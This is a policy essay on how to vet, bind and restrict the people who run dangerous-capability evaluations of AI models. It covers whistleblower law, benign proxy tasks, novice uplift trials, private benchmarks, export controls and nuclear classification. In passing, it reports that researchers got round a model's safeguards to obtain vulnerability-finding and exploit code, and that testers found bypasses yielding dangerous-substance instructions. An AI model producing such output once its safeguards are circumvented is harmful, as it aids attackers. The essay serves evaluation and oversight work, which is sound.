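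Redaction rules only partly answer this objection, because they show that evidence is missing but don't supply it. Independent review can do more if the reviewers see the full text. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. The company refused a week later. White (2026), the head of its British office, accepted in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that scrutinises AI in private.

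Byrne has the stronger argument in that exchange, at least where the secret is commercial. A parliamentary committee doesn't compete with Anthropic, and if it keeps the copy confidential, no rival gains anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more willing to accept the redactions if that was the only way to get a report, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. The argument applies less well to weapons. A committee of politicians gains little from reading a model's advice on a pathogen, and each additional reader adds some risk, so a government scientist who can judge whether the advice would work is a better second reader.

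Researchers could also do more testing without an NDA. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, experts at a workshop called for legal safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators who test systems in good faith. These would help researchers who study public models, but wouldn't give them a helpful-only version, which a developer has no obligation to provide. Researchers would also still have to decide for themselves what was safe to publish.

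### Whistleblower protection for outside experts

Suppose Ferreira concludes that a model gives real help with a weapon and the company releases it anyway. Publishing her evidence could spread dangerous knowledge, so she needs a way to report it confidentially to someone with the power to act. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, whether she counts as an employee, and whether the company has broken a law or only done something dangerous.

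| Law | Status | Does it cover outside experts? | What they may report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | In force | Yes, any individual | Suspected lawbreaking, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer |
| US law on defence contractors (title 10, section 4701) | In force | Employees of contractors and subcontractors, and personal services contractors | Misconduct on the contract, or serious danger to the public |
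| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | In force | No, only a developer's employees who work on serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | In force through national laws | Yes, including the self-employed and contractors' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| UK Employment Rights Act (1996) | In force | Some, depending on how they work | Crimes, other breaches of law, or dangers to health and safety |
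| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Independent contractors | Breaches of law, and dangers from AI |

In the United States, Ferreira is best protected if she suspects a crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields her from liability under trade secret law when she reports it in confidence, and a company that leaves notice of this protection out of a consultant's NDA can lose the right to some kinds of damages against that consultant. The act doesn't help her if the release was dangerous but legal. California's law covers that case, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons. However, it protects employees, and she is a contractor.

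A federal bill would close most of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to dismiss, threaten, blacklist or harass people for lawful reports, and this protection would extend to independent contractors' terms of work. The National Whistleblower Center stresses that people could report significant risks even if no existing law prohibits them. They could report to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement or members of Congress.

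The bill still leaves out some people who test models. It defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so its staff would apparently have no claim against Anthropic if the company punished them for a report, for example by ending their access. The same might be true of a bounty participant who never wins a prize. In July 2026, AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, proposed covering everyone with access to a system under a written agreement. That would include unpaid evaluators, and an NDA might count as the agreement.

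Congress is also revising the whistleblower rules for defence contractors, which matter when an evaluator works under a military contract. The Senate passed its version in May 2026 (congress.wiki, 2026). The House passed its own on 20 July, and Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Senate Mulls Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors* (2026) reported in early August that the Senate was considering it. Under the House bill, as summarised in congress.wiki's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, nobody could require covered workers to waive their whistleblower rights, so an NDA couldn't remove them.

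Even before any of these bills becomes law, a developer can write an NDA that allows experts, paid or unpaid, to report danger as well as lawbreaking. For hazardous evaluations, the NDA should also name a government office equipped to receive the details, because sending a model's weapons advice to a general complaints address would share it with people who haven't been vetted.

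## Limiting what each participant can learn or take away

A participant who passes a background check and signs an NDA can still break the agreement, so evaluators can also design the test so that a dishonest participant leaves with little of value. The most thorough way is to remove the dangerous content from the task. Where that would spoil the measurement, they can divide the material, watch the people who handle it and restrict who gets the finished dataset.

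### Benign proxies and the law

Benign proxy tasks, which stand in for dangerous work, make a test safer. They also help evaluators comply with weapons treaties and security laws, which Bengio and colleagues warn a study could break by accident.

Weapons law covers more than finished weapons. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a national security benchmark (a standard test for AI models), matches its categories of harm to American, South Korean and international law. For biology, it lists the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans developing, producing, acquiring and transferring biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the equivalent treaty for chemistry, and the benchmark's chemical category includes advice on synthesis and help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The treaties bind governments, which pass criminal laws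 that bind laboratories and companies.

Both treaties permit peaceful and defensive research, so studying a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine doesn't violate them. An experiment in which novices tried to produce a weapon agent with a chatbot's help would be much harder to defend, because the organisers would have to argue that their purpose was protective even though the participants were doing what the law forbids. The organisers can avoid this problem by having the novices grow harmless bacteria instead. A realistic task is also hard to validate openly, because checking it against what governments know about weapons programmes requires a clearance, and evaluators who have one can't publish the comparison. Tasks from an ordinary teaching laboratory don't need this check.

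Even a quiz on the right subject measures weapons risk only indirectly. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Beam model scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, a public quiz on weapons-relevant chemistry, and the best model in the comparison scored 78.2%. According to the report, a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help someone make or use a chemical weapon.

### Two laboratory studies with harmless materials

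In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind, 153 novices spent eight weeks working through a harmless version of building a virus. All had internet access, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus. The researchers kept these tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so someone who completed them all would not have made any part of a weapon. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, the bacteria and the virus were harmless laboratory varieties, and the last task used RNA unrelated to the virus.

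Participants would still have gone home with the skills. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts over 39 four-hour sessions. A proxy task that measures a skill well also gives people practice in it, even when the materials are harmless.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had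 only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial doesn't exclude a moderate benefit.

Splitting the work also narrowed what the trial could show. Participants never had to join the steps into one project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified the DNA work. A real attacker would have to manage all of this, and the trial does not show whether a model would help. The paper's methods section mentions no background check or NDA.

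The second study took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 2024 the laboratory announced a study with OpenAI of how well experts could carry out standard laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, which handles images and voice as well as text (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). The published pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues), instead tested people with no laboratory experience, who used a later model, o1, through text. Volunteers in earlier trials had found video and voice distracting, and the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

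Ten employees took part, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. The pilot can't show whether the model helped, because the final difference was one person and specialists assisted anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should mainly describe how people and models interact instead of testing for statistical significance. That position is convenient for a pilot this small, but it has some merit, because they learned about the red button by watching people work and would not have found it from a pass rate.

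The paper's first requirement for a proxy is that no likely mistake can create a hazard. A task isn't safe if its harmless materials would become dangerous when combined, even if the instructions never call for combining them. The organisers also kept participants apart and observed them, for safety and to stop them copying one another. The paper mentions ethics review, consent and laboratory training, but no background check, clearance or NDA. All ten participants already worked at Los Alamos, so their employer had presumably screened them when it hired them.

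### Sensitive questions for non-scientists

Zhang, Knight and colleagues used more sensitive material in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written biology questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks. The researchers compared work done using several AI models with work done using only the internet.

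Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On a private test about handling human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts without models scored 31.0%. On a long virology task, however, novices with and without models did about equally well. The organisers had given every participant the key published paper, which removed the need to find it and may have hidden some of the models' benefit. Information that evaluators supply or withhold for safety can shift a result in the same way.

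The screening appears to have been light. Participants agreed not to share the questions outside the study, but the paper's account of recruitment and confidentiality doesn't mention a background check or say whether the agreement was a formal NDA. Most participants in the written tasks were hourly staff who worked in person, so the organisers at least knew who they were.

### Dividing the material and hiding the answers

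In both laboratory studies one person could attempt every step. A question set can be divided so that each person reads only part of it, and the larger the panel, the smaller each part. The virology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues had 60 tasks, with two people on each. If the ten participants shared the work evenly, each saw twelve tasks, a fifth of the set. With thirty participants, each would have seen four. But a larger panel also raises the chance of admitting someone with bad intent, so an evaluator has to weigh that risk against how much each person learns.

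Dividing tasks among participants protects sensitive information much less when they have access to a capable model, because someone given only one stage of a process can ask the model about the next.

Withholding the answer key stops test-takers from leaving with a verified set of solutions, but they can still work out answers themselves, which is what the evaluator pays them to do. Zhang and colleagues also hid the answers from the team members who collected the data, except for two tests whose answers were already public. Staff who don't know the answers can't leak them or drop hints. This protection lasts only until marking begins, because graders need the answers.

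### Rooms, logs and hidden names

Staff in a supervised room can stop participants from photographing the screen or phoning a friend, though not from remembering what they read. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific confiscated phones in their 2024 study to prevent such photos and calls. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging on the study's devices and let participants read online forums but not post. They did this mainly to keep outside help from distorting the results, but the restrictions also make it harder to send material out.

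Logging records what people do but does not prevent it. Hong and colleagues tracked searches, open documents and time spent in each application. The platform used by Zhang and colleagues recorded every request to a model, though they concede that people could have used other models elsewhere. In Hong's trial, four of the 76 people assigned to internet-only work admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study help. Logs of a helpful-only model also create a hazard by collecting the most dangerous answers in one place, indexed by question, so they need at least as much protection as the test itself.

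Evaluators can hide a model's name to protect the developer's plans and stop testers from scoring a famous product too generously. This is often ineffective because a regular user may recognise the model's style. It also doesn't limit access to hazardous content, since a dangerous answer is just as useful to someone who doesn't know which company's model wrote it. Neither of the studies that gave novices several models hid the names, because participants had to choose between models as an ordinary user would. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the tests code names to make cheating harder.

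### DualChem and other private test sets

A held-out test set is one that its owner keeps private. People can look up the answers to public tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of them early.

Scale used this approach for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company built it under a research agreement with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the data is "held out" and that models must never have seen it.

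DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions, each of which could serve either legitimate research or harm. Chemists wrote the questions, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and government specialists helped decide which subjects to cover (Sehwag, 2026). Models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help. *Introducing DualChem* does not describe any vetting of the writers or participants, any agreements they signed, or the terms on which an outside researcher could see the questions.

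A question set gets harder to keep private the more it is used. Each time an evaluator sends questions to a model on a developer's servers, the developer receives a copy, though without the answers, and Scale tested more than 30 models. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the developer complies. Outsiders also struggle to judge a private test. Sehwag reports that models often disagreed with experts about how risky a question was, and a reader who suspects the experts were wrong would need to see the questions.

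A canary string offers some protection once a dataset has leaked. It is a long random code that the dataset's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. The makers can also prompt a finished model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on text containing it. That text may only have been a web page that mentions the code, so the test doesn't prove that the model learned the questions. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it, and neither method works on copies without the code, such as a question someone retypes into a chatbot. A canary also can't reveal that a person has read the file.

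Private test sets also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real-world risk. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder questions, which are often the ones they least want leaked.

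### Who may have the finished dataset

Evaluators can sort material by how much harm it could do and set different rules for each level. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, divides chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private high-risk tests. The high-risk tests cover work that corresponds directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them, so even a test that uses a stand-in can be too sensitive to publish. The tiers also depend on the evaluator's judgment. Meta classes as high-risk the pathogen test that Zhang and colleagues gave to people with degrees in subjects such as English and film.

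Microsoft set up a more formal system for its 2025 study in *Science*, in which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders sometimes missed them. The suppliers improved their software before publication, but the full data could still help someone evade it. Microsoft therefore entrusted the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and biosecurity experts review the request. The material is tiered by hazard, and successful applicants sign terms that include nondisclosure.

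This lets other scientists check the work without giving the data to everyone. It can't retrieve a file from an approved user who copies it, and the review has all the difficulties of vetting. Someone must also decide which datasets need such treatment. *CompleteRXN* (2026), a paper about filling gaps in open databases of chemical reactions, marks a checklist question about safeguards for high-risk data as not applicable, because its data came from public sources and posed no significant risk of misuse. That is probably right for ordinary reactions, though a dataset selected from public sources isn't necessarily harmless.

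### Does a harmless task mean lighter vetting?

These cases suggest that studies with more harmless tasks have lighter vetting and larger samples, but provide less evidence about real weapons work. A comparison with the two larger studies of written threats supports only part of this pattern.

| Study | What participants did | People | Screening and secrecy in the published account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
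| OpenAI and Gryphon | Answered questions about creating biological threats | 100 | US persons only, criminal check, NDA |
| Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios | 527 | Staff checked each registrant against the entry criteria |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered dual-use biology questions and did computer tasks | 57 | Agreement not to share questions |
| Hong and colleagues | Did harmless laboratory tasks | 153 | No background check or NDA mentioned |
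| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Did one harmless laboratory task | 10 | No background check or NDA mentioned, but all were existing employees |

At the extremes, stricter vetting went with more sensitive material. OpenAI's study had sensitive questions and strict checks, while the laboratory trials had harmless materials and apparently no checks. Zhang and colleagues, however, combined sensitive questions with little visible screening. Each organisation's customs may explain its vetting as much as the hazard does.

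Sample size doesn't follow the pattern. The smallest study used harmless bacteria, and the largest asked for attack plans. OpenAI limited its number of participants partly because of information hazards, but the time each participant has to spend probably matters more. Hong's participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in a laboratory. OpenAI's 100 participants had five hours each, or 500 hours at most.

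A test can differ from weapons work in its activity as well as its content, so the claim about weaker inference needs the most correction. Some of the same models that helped novices a great deal with written questions in Zhang's study gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work in Hong's. Hong's trial is better evidence of whether a beginner can carry out laboratory work, even though its harmless materials were further from a weapon.

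A harmless proxy task is misleading to the extent that it lacks obstacles found in the dangerous process. A few vetted specialists could compare the two and publish how many of the dangerous process's hard steps the proxy includes, without naming those steps. Novice participants would then never need to see the dangerous process.

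## Nationality rules and export control

A developer can turn away every foreign applicant even when its work involves no classified information. OpenAI and Gryphon admitted only US persons to their 2024 study, and export control gives other American evaluators a legal reason to do the same. US export law restricts what technical information people may send abroad, and it also applies when they show that information to a foreign colleague in the United States.

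### Deemed exports

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the Commerce Department's rules, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. U.S. citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum aren't foreign persons under these rules. An emailed document, a shared screen or a conversation can be a release, but the mere possibility of seeing controlled technology is not.

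The maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can also fine a company for an honest mistake. A cautious evaluator would have to check every question, and every answer a model might give, against the control lists before admitting even one foreign grader. A rule admitting only US persons avoids that work, so it can be attractive even when almost none of the material is controlled.

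A citizens-only rule is legally risky for the employer because US law generally forbids rejecting permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum over their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about how it had combined export checks with hiring.

### The three sets of rules

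| Rules | Department | Information covered | Example in an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | State | Technical data on items in the US Munitions List, including nerve agents and pathogens modified to cause more casualties | An unpublished method for producing a nerve agent |
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Commerce | Technology for civilian items with military uses, including many natural pathogens, precursor chemicals and some laboratory equipment | Unpublished production details for a listed pathogen |
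| 10 CFR Part 810 | Energy | Unclassified technology and assistance for reactors and for producing nuclear material | Unpublished details of uranium enrichment |

None of the three is the main control on nuclear weapon design, most of which is Restricted Data and therefore classified.

The rules also differ in how they treat nationality. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship, so they treat a British citizen who was born an Iranian citizen as British. The ITAR count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as well as any current permanent residency, so a release to the same person is also an export to Iran. Part 810 gives general permission to share much civil reactor technology with a list of countries that includes Britain. Sharing enrichment or reprocessing technology requires specific permission from the Secretary of Energy, whichever country is involved.

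Researchers have gone to prison under the arms rules. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for giving two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled data from an Air Force drone project.

All three sets of rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The ITAR limit the fundamental research exemption to accredited American universities and colleges. Under the EAR, researchers lose it if they accept restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons, although a sponsor may briefly review a paper to remove its own confidential information. An NDA that covers an expert's findings is such a restriction, so a developer that imposes one to contain a hazard can bring the unpublished results under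 export control. The developer then has a stronger reason to exclude foreign experts.

### Where questions and answers fall

Export controls usually exempt questions that an expert assembles from published papers, because the information is already public. The expert's selection of papers can still create an information hazard. Someone may therefore be free to send a hazardous set of questions to almost any country, but need a licence to share a routine detail of factory equipment.

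Model answers are harder to classify. An answer that repeats a textbook contains published information, but a model could combine public facts into a working method that nobody has published. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual outputs could count as controlled technology if they supply information necessary to develop a controlled item. A developer can't know before running the test which answers would qualify. It could ask US persons to read the answers first and pass on only those that repeat public material, but this would remove the answers where a foreign expert's opinion would be most useful.

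The grader's comments may be the most sensitive part of an evaluation. If an American virologist draws on unpublished laboratory experience to correct a model's answer, the correction is more likely to be export-controlled than anything the model wrote. Evaluators can reduce the hazard by having graders name the type of error without supplying the correct step, which also helps with export control.

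### One answer and three graders

Suppose Ana Ferreira, the invented Brazilian virologist, is now a permanent resident of the United States. The developer asks her to grade an answer about growing a listed pathogen. The developer also asks a Brazilian colleague visiting her university on a temporary visa and a British scientist in London.

If the answer contains only published information, all three can read it under export law, though the developer may still have its own reasons to separate them.

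Now suppose the answer includes unpublished production details that the EAR control. Ferreira can still read it because she is a US person. Showing it to her visiting colleague is a deemed export to Brazil, and sending it to London is an ordinary export to Britain. Commerce requires a licence to export production technology for listed pathogens to any country, including close allies, so the developer needs a licence for each of the other two graders.

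Commerce generally waives the licence requirement for technology on some chemical plant equipment when it goes to members of the Australia Group, governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. The group includes Britain but not Brazil, so a chemist in London could read a model's answer about such equipment without a licence, while a Brazilian down the corridor from Ferreira could need one to read the same answer.

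If the answer concerned a pathogen modified as a weapon, the ITAR would apply, and the developer would normally need the State Department's permission to share it with either foreign grader. The scientist in London would also have to consider British export law before sending detailed technical comments back.

### The June 2026 directive

These examples hold only if the content of an answer decides whether someone needs a licence. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government instead treated access to a model as the export, whatever the model answered.

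Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners in cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

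Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This was a problem because the service had hundreds of millions of users. A developer wouldn't face it with a small panel of graders whose passports it had already inspected.

The immediate concern was hacking rather than CBRN weapons. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

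*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used section 744.22(b) to restrict people from every country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

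Commerce had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay applies similar reasoning to AI. Someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. That weakens an objection Commerce might raise, that a rival can train a copy on a model's answers. The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, and a bill then before Congress to give Commerce power over remote access suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. Giving an evaluator the weights themselves, however, probably is a release of technology.

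In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (US House of Representatives, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order and whether comparable models remained unrestricted. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

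On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order to allow Mythos to go to named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal did not settle whether access to a model is an export. If it is, a foreign red teamer needs a licence even to ask a harmless question.

### Did British evaluators lose access?

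UK AISI had tested Fable and Mythos before their release. The order made no public exception for allied governments, and Anthropic disabled the models for all users, so the institute probably lost access too. Official statements suggest this but do not confirm it. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that the institute had tested both models and agreed that they were now unavailable worldwide, but did not mention the institute's own access. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the models had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". British officials were seeking an exemption at the time.

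AISI's later exclusions did not depend on a published export order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that the reason was unconfirmed. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

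Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. An official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). The administration reversed the request in October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. An American developer can therefore exclude AISI, and a foreign expert with an excellent record can lose access because of their employer's country.

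### Cooperation without the dangerous material

Evaluators can still compare methods across borders if they don't share controlled information. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a group that does this for tests of biological capabilities. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. SecureBio gives technical advice. The members work for organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. They join by invitation, and the group doesn't publish their names.

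Participants may discuss only lawfully public information and must keep their analysis at a high level. They can't exchange exact prompts, jailbreaks, laboratory protocols or troubleshooting advice, even with names removed. The group also bars the exchange of non-public "technical data or technology", the terms the ITAR and the EAR use for controlled information. Keeping to public material should let a Chinese and an American evaluator talk without a licence, because the published-information exemption covers what they discuss.

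Much useful work is possible within these limits. Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". A shared reporting template would reveal this. The group also plans to give members the same published or hypothetical result and ask what they would decide about safeguards or release. If they disagree, they can find out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or used different thresholds.

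Better reporting can't show that two private tests measure the same ability. That would require comparing the questions or running both tests on the same models, and the members can't exchange unpublished questions or results. They can design a comparison together from public material, then each run it in their own country and publish the results.

### Who the rules keep out

The main security argument for nationality rules is that a foreign government can recruit its own citizens or threaten their relatives. A participant who returns home may also be beyond the reach of American courts, and background checks tend to be weaker for people who have spent most of their lives abroad. Officials had a recent example in mind in June. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the White House said Anthropic had given Mythos to an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close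 to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had since revoked.

This argument is strongest for unpublished technology that a foreign state lacks. It is weaker for the questions in most biological evaluations, because they test whether a model could help a novice or a small group, and a state weapons programme can hire its own virologists. A US-persons rule also doesn't exclude disloyal Americans, such as those in the National Research Council's espionage cases.

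A US-persons rule can exclude a large part of the workforce. The National Science Board reported that about 43% of doctorate-level scientists and engineers in the United States in 2021 were foreign-born. That figure covers all fields and overstates the rule's effect, because many of these people have become citizens or permanent residents. The visa status of postdoctoral researchers is a better guide to whom the rule excludes. People on temporary visas hold more than half of postdoctoral posts in science, engineering and health at American universities, and in biology, postdocs do much of the daily laboratory work that evaluators want to ask about.

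Excluding allies also removes testers who may find what others missed. In the June debate, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for dangerous substances. The minister confirmed the testing but not that finding. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders made a related argument in a letter asking the administration to lift the June order. They argued that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, so the order took a tool from defenders while adversaries kept advancing, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

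A list of approved organisations would be more precise than a ban on foreigners. Commerce used such a list on 26 June to exempt named partners and their foreign employees. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could name AISI and let its staff test a model before release, with separate licences for any controlled weapons information they need.

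## How security clearances work and why nuclear knowledge requires them

An export licence can let a foreign scientist see controlled technology, but not classified information. To check whether a model has derived classified details of nuclear weapon design, an evaluator needs people who already know those details. In the United States, those people must hold security clearances.

### Secret from the moment it exists

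Congress created a category for atomic secrets, called Restricted Data, in 1946. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 law continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it.

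Most other secret information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, softens this somewhat. It presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the department's director of classification rules on it. The director can keep it classified only after finding that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national security. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify it.

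The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who produced the data. A physicist working alone at home could create it, and on a literal reading, so could a chatbot. Under the regulations, however, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though it can leave out the details.

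On the stricter reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the Act covers a model's answer before the Secretary of Energy signs anything, and the signature only confirms this. A developer would be unwise to rely on the milder reading, that the answer stays unclassified until the Secretary signs, because the Act's criminal penalties apply to Restricted Data as the Act defines it. Someone who discloses such data with reason to believe that this will harm the United States faces up to ten years in prison.

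Combining public facts can also produce classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, two unclassified facts may become classified when joined in a particular way, and a large collection of such facts may become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness.

Much nuclear knowledge is nevertheless open. The rules presume that basic physics, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs, including retired ones, and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified. An evaluator can therefore use uncleared graders to test a model on reactor physics, but not to judge whether its bomb design would work.

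### The *Progressive* case

The government has tried only once to enforce the doctrine against a publisher in court, according to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*. In March 1979 it asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said the article came from public sources and interviews. The judge still issued a preliminary injunction.

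The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. One trial judge had provisionally accepted the government's argument, but no higher court ever decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

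The dispute was part of a wider argument over government control of private research. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 House of Representatives report, covered Restricted Data, secret patents and cryptography. The Energy Department itself has called the doctrine controversial, according to the entry *Born secret*. The case doesn't settle what would happen to an AI company, but it suggests that a court may be willing to silence a private party before examining the doctrine.

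### Why biology is different

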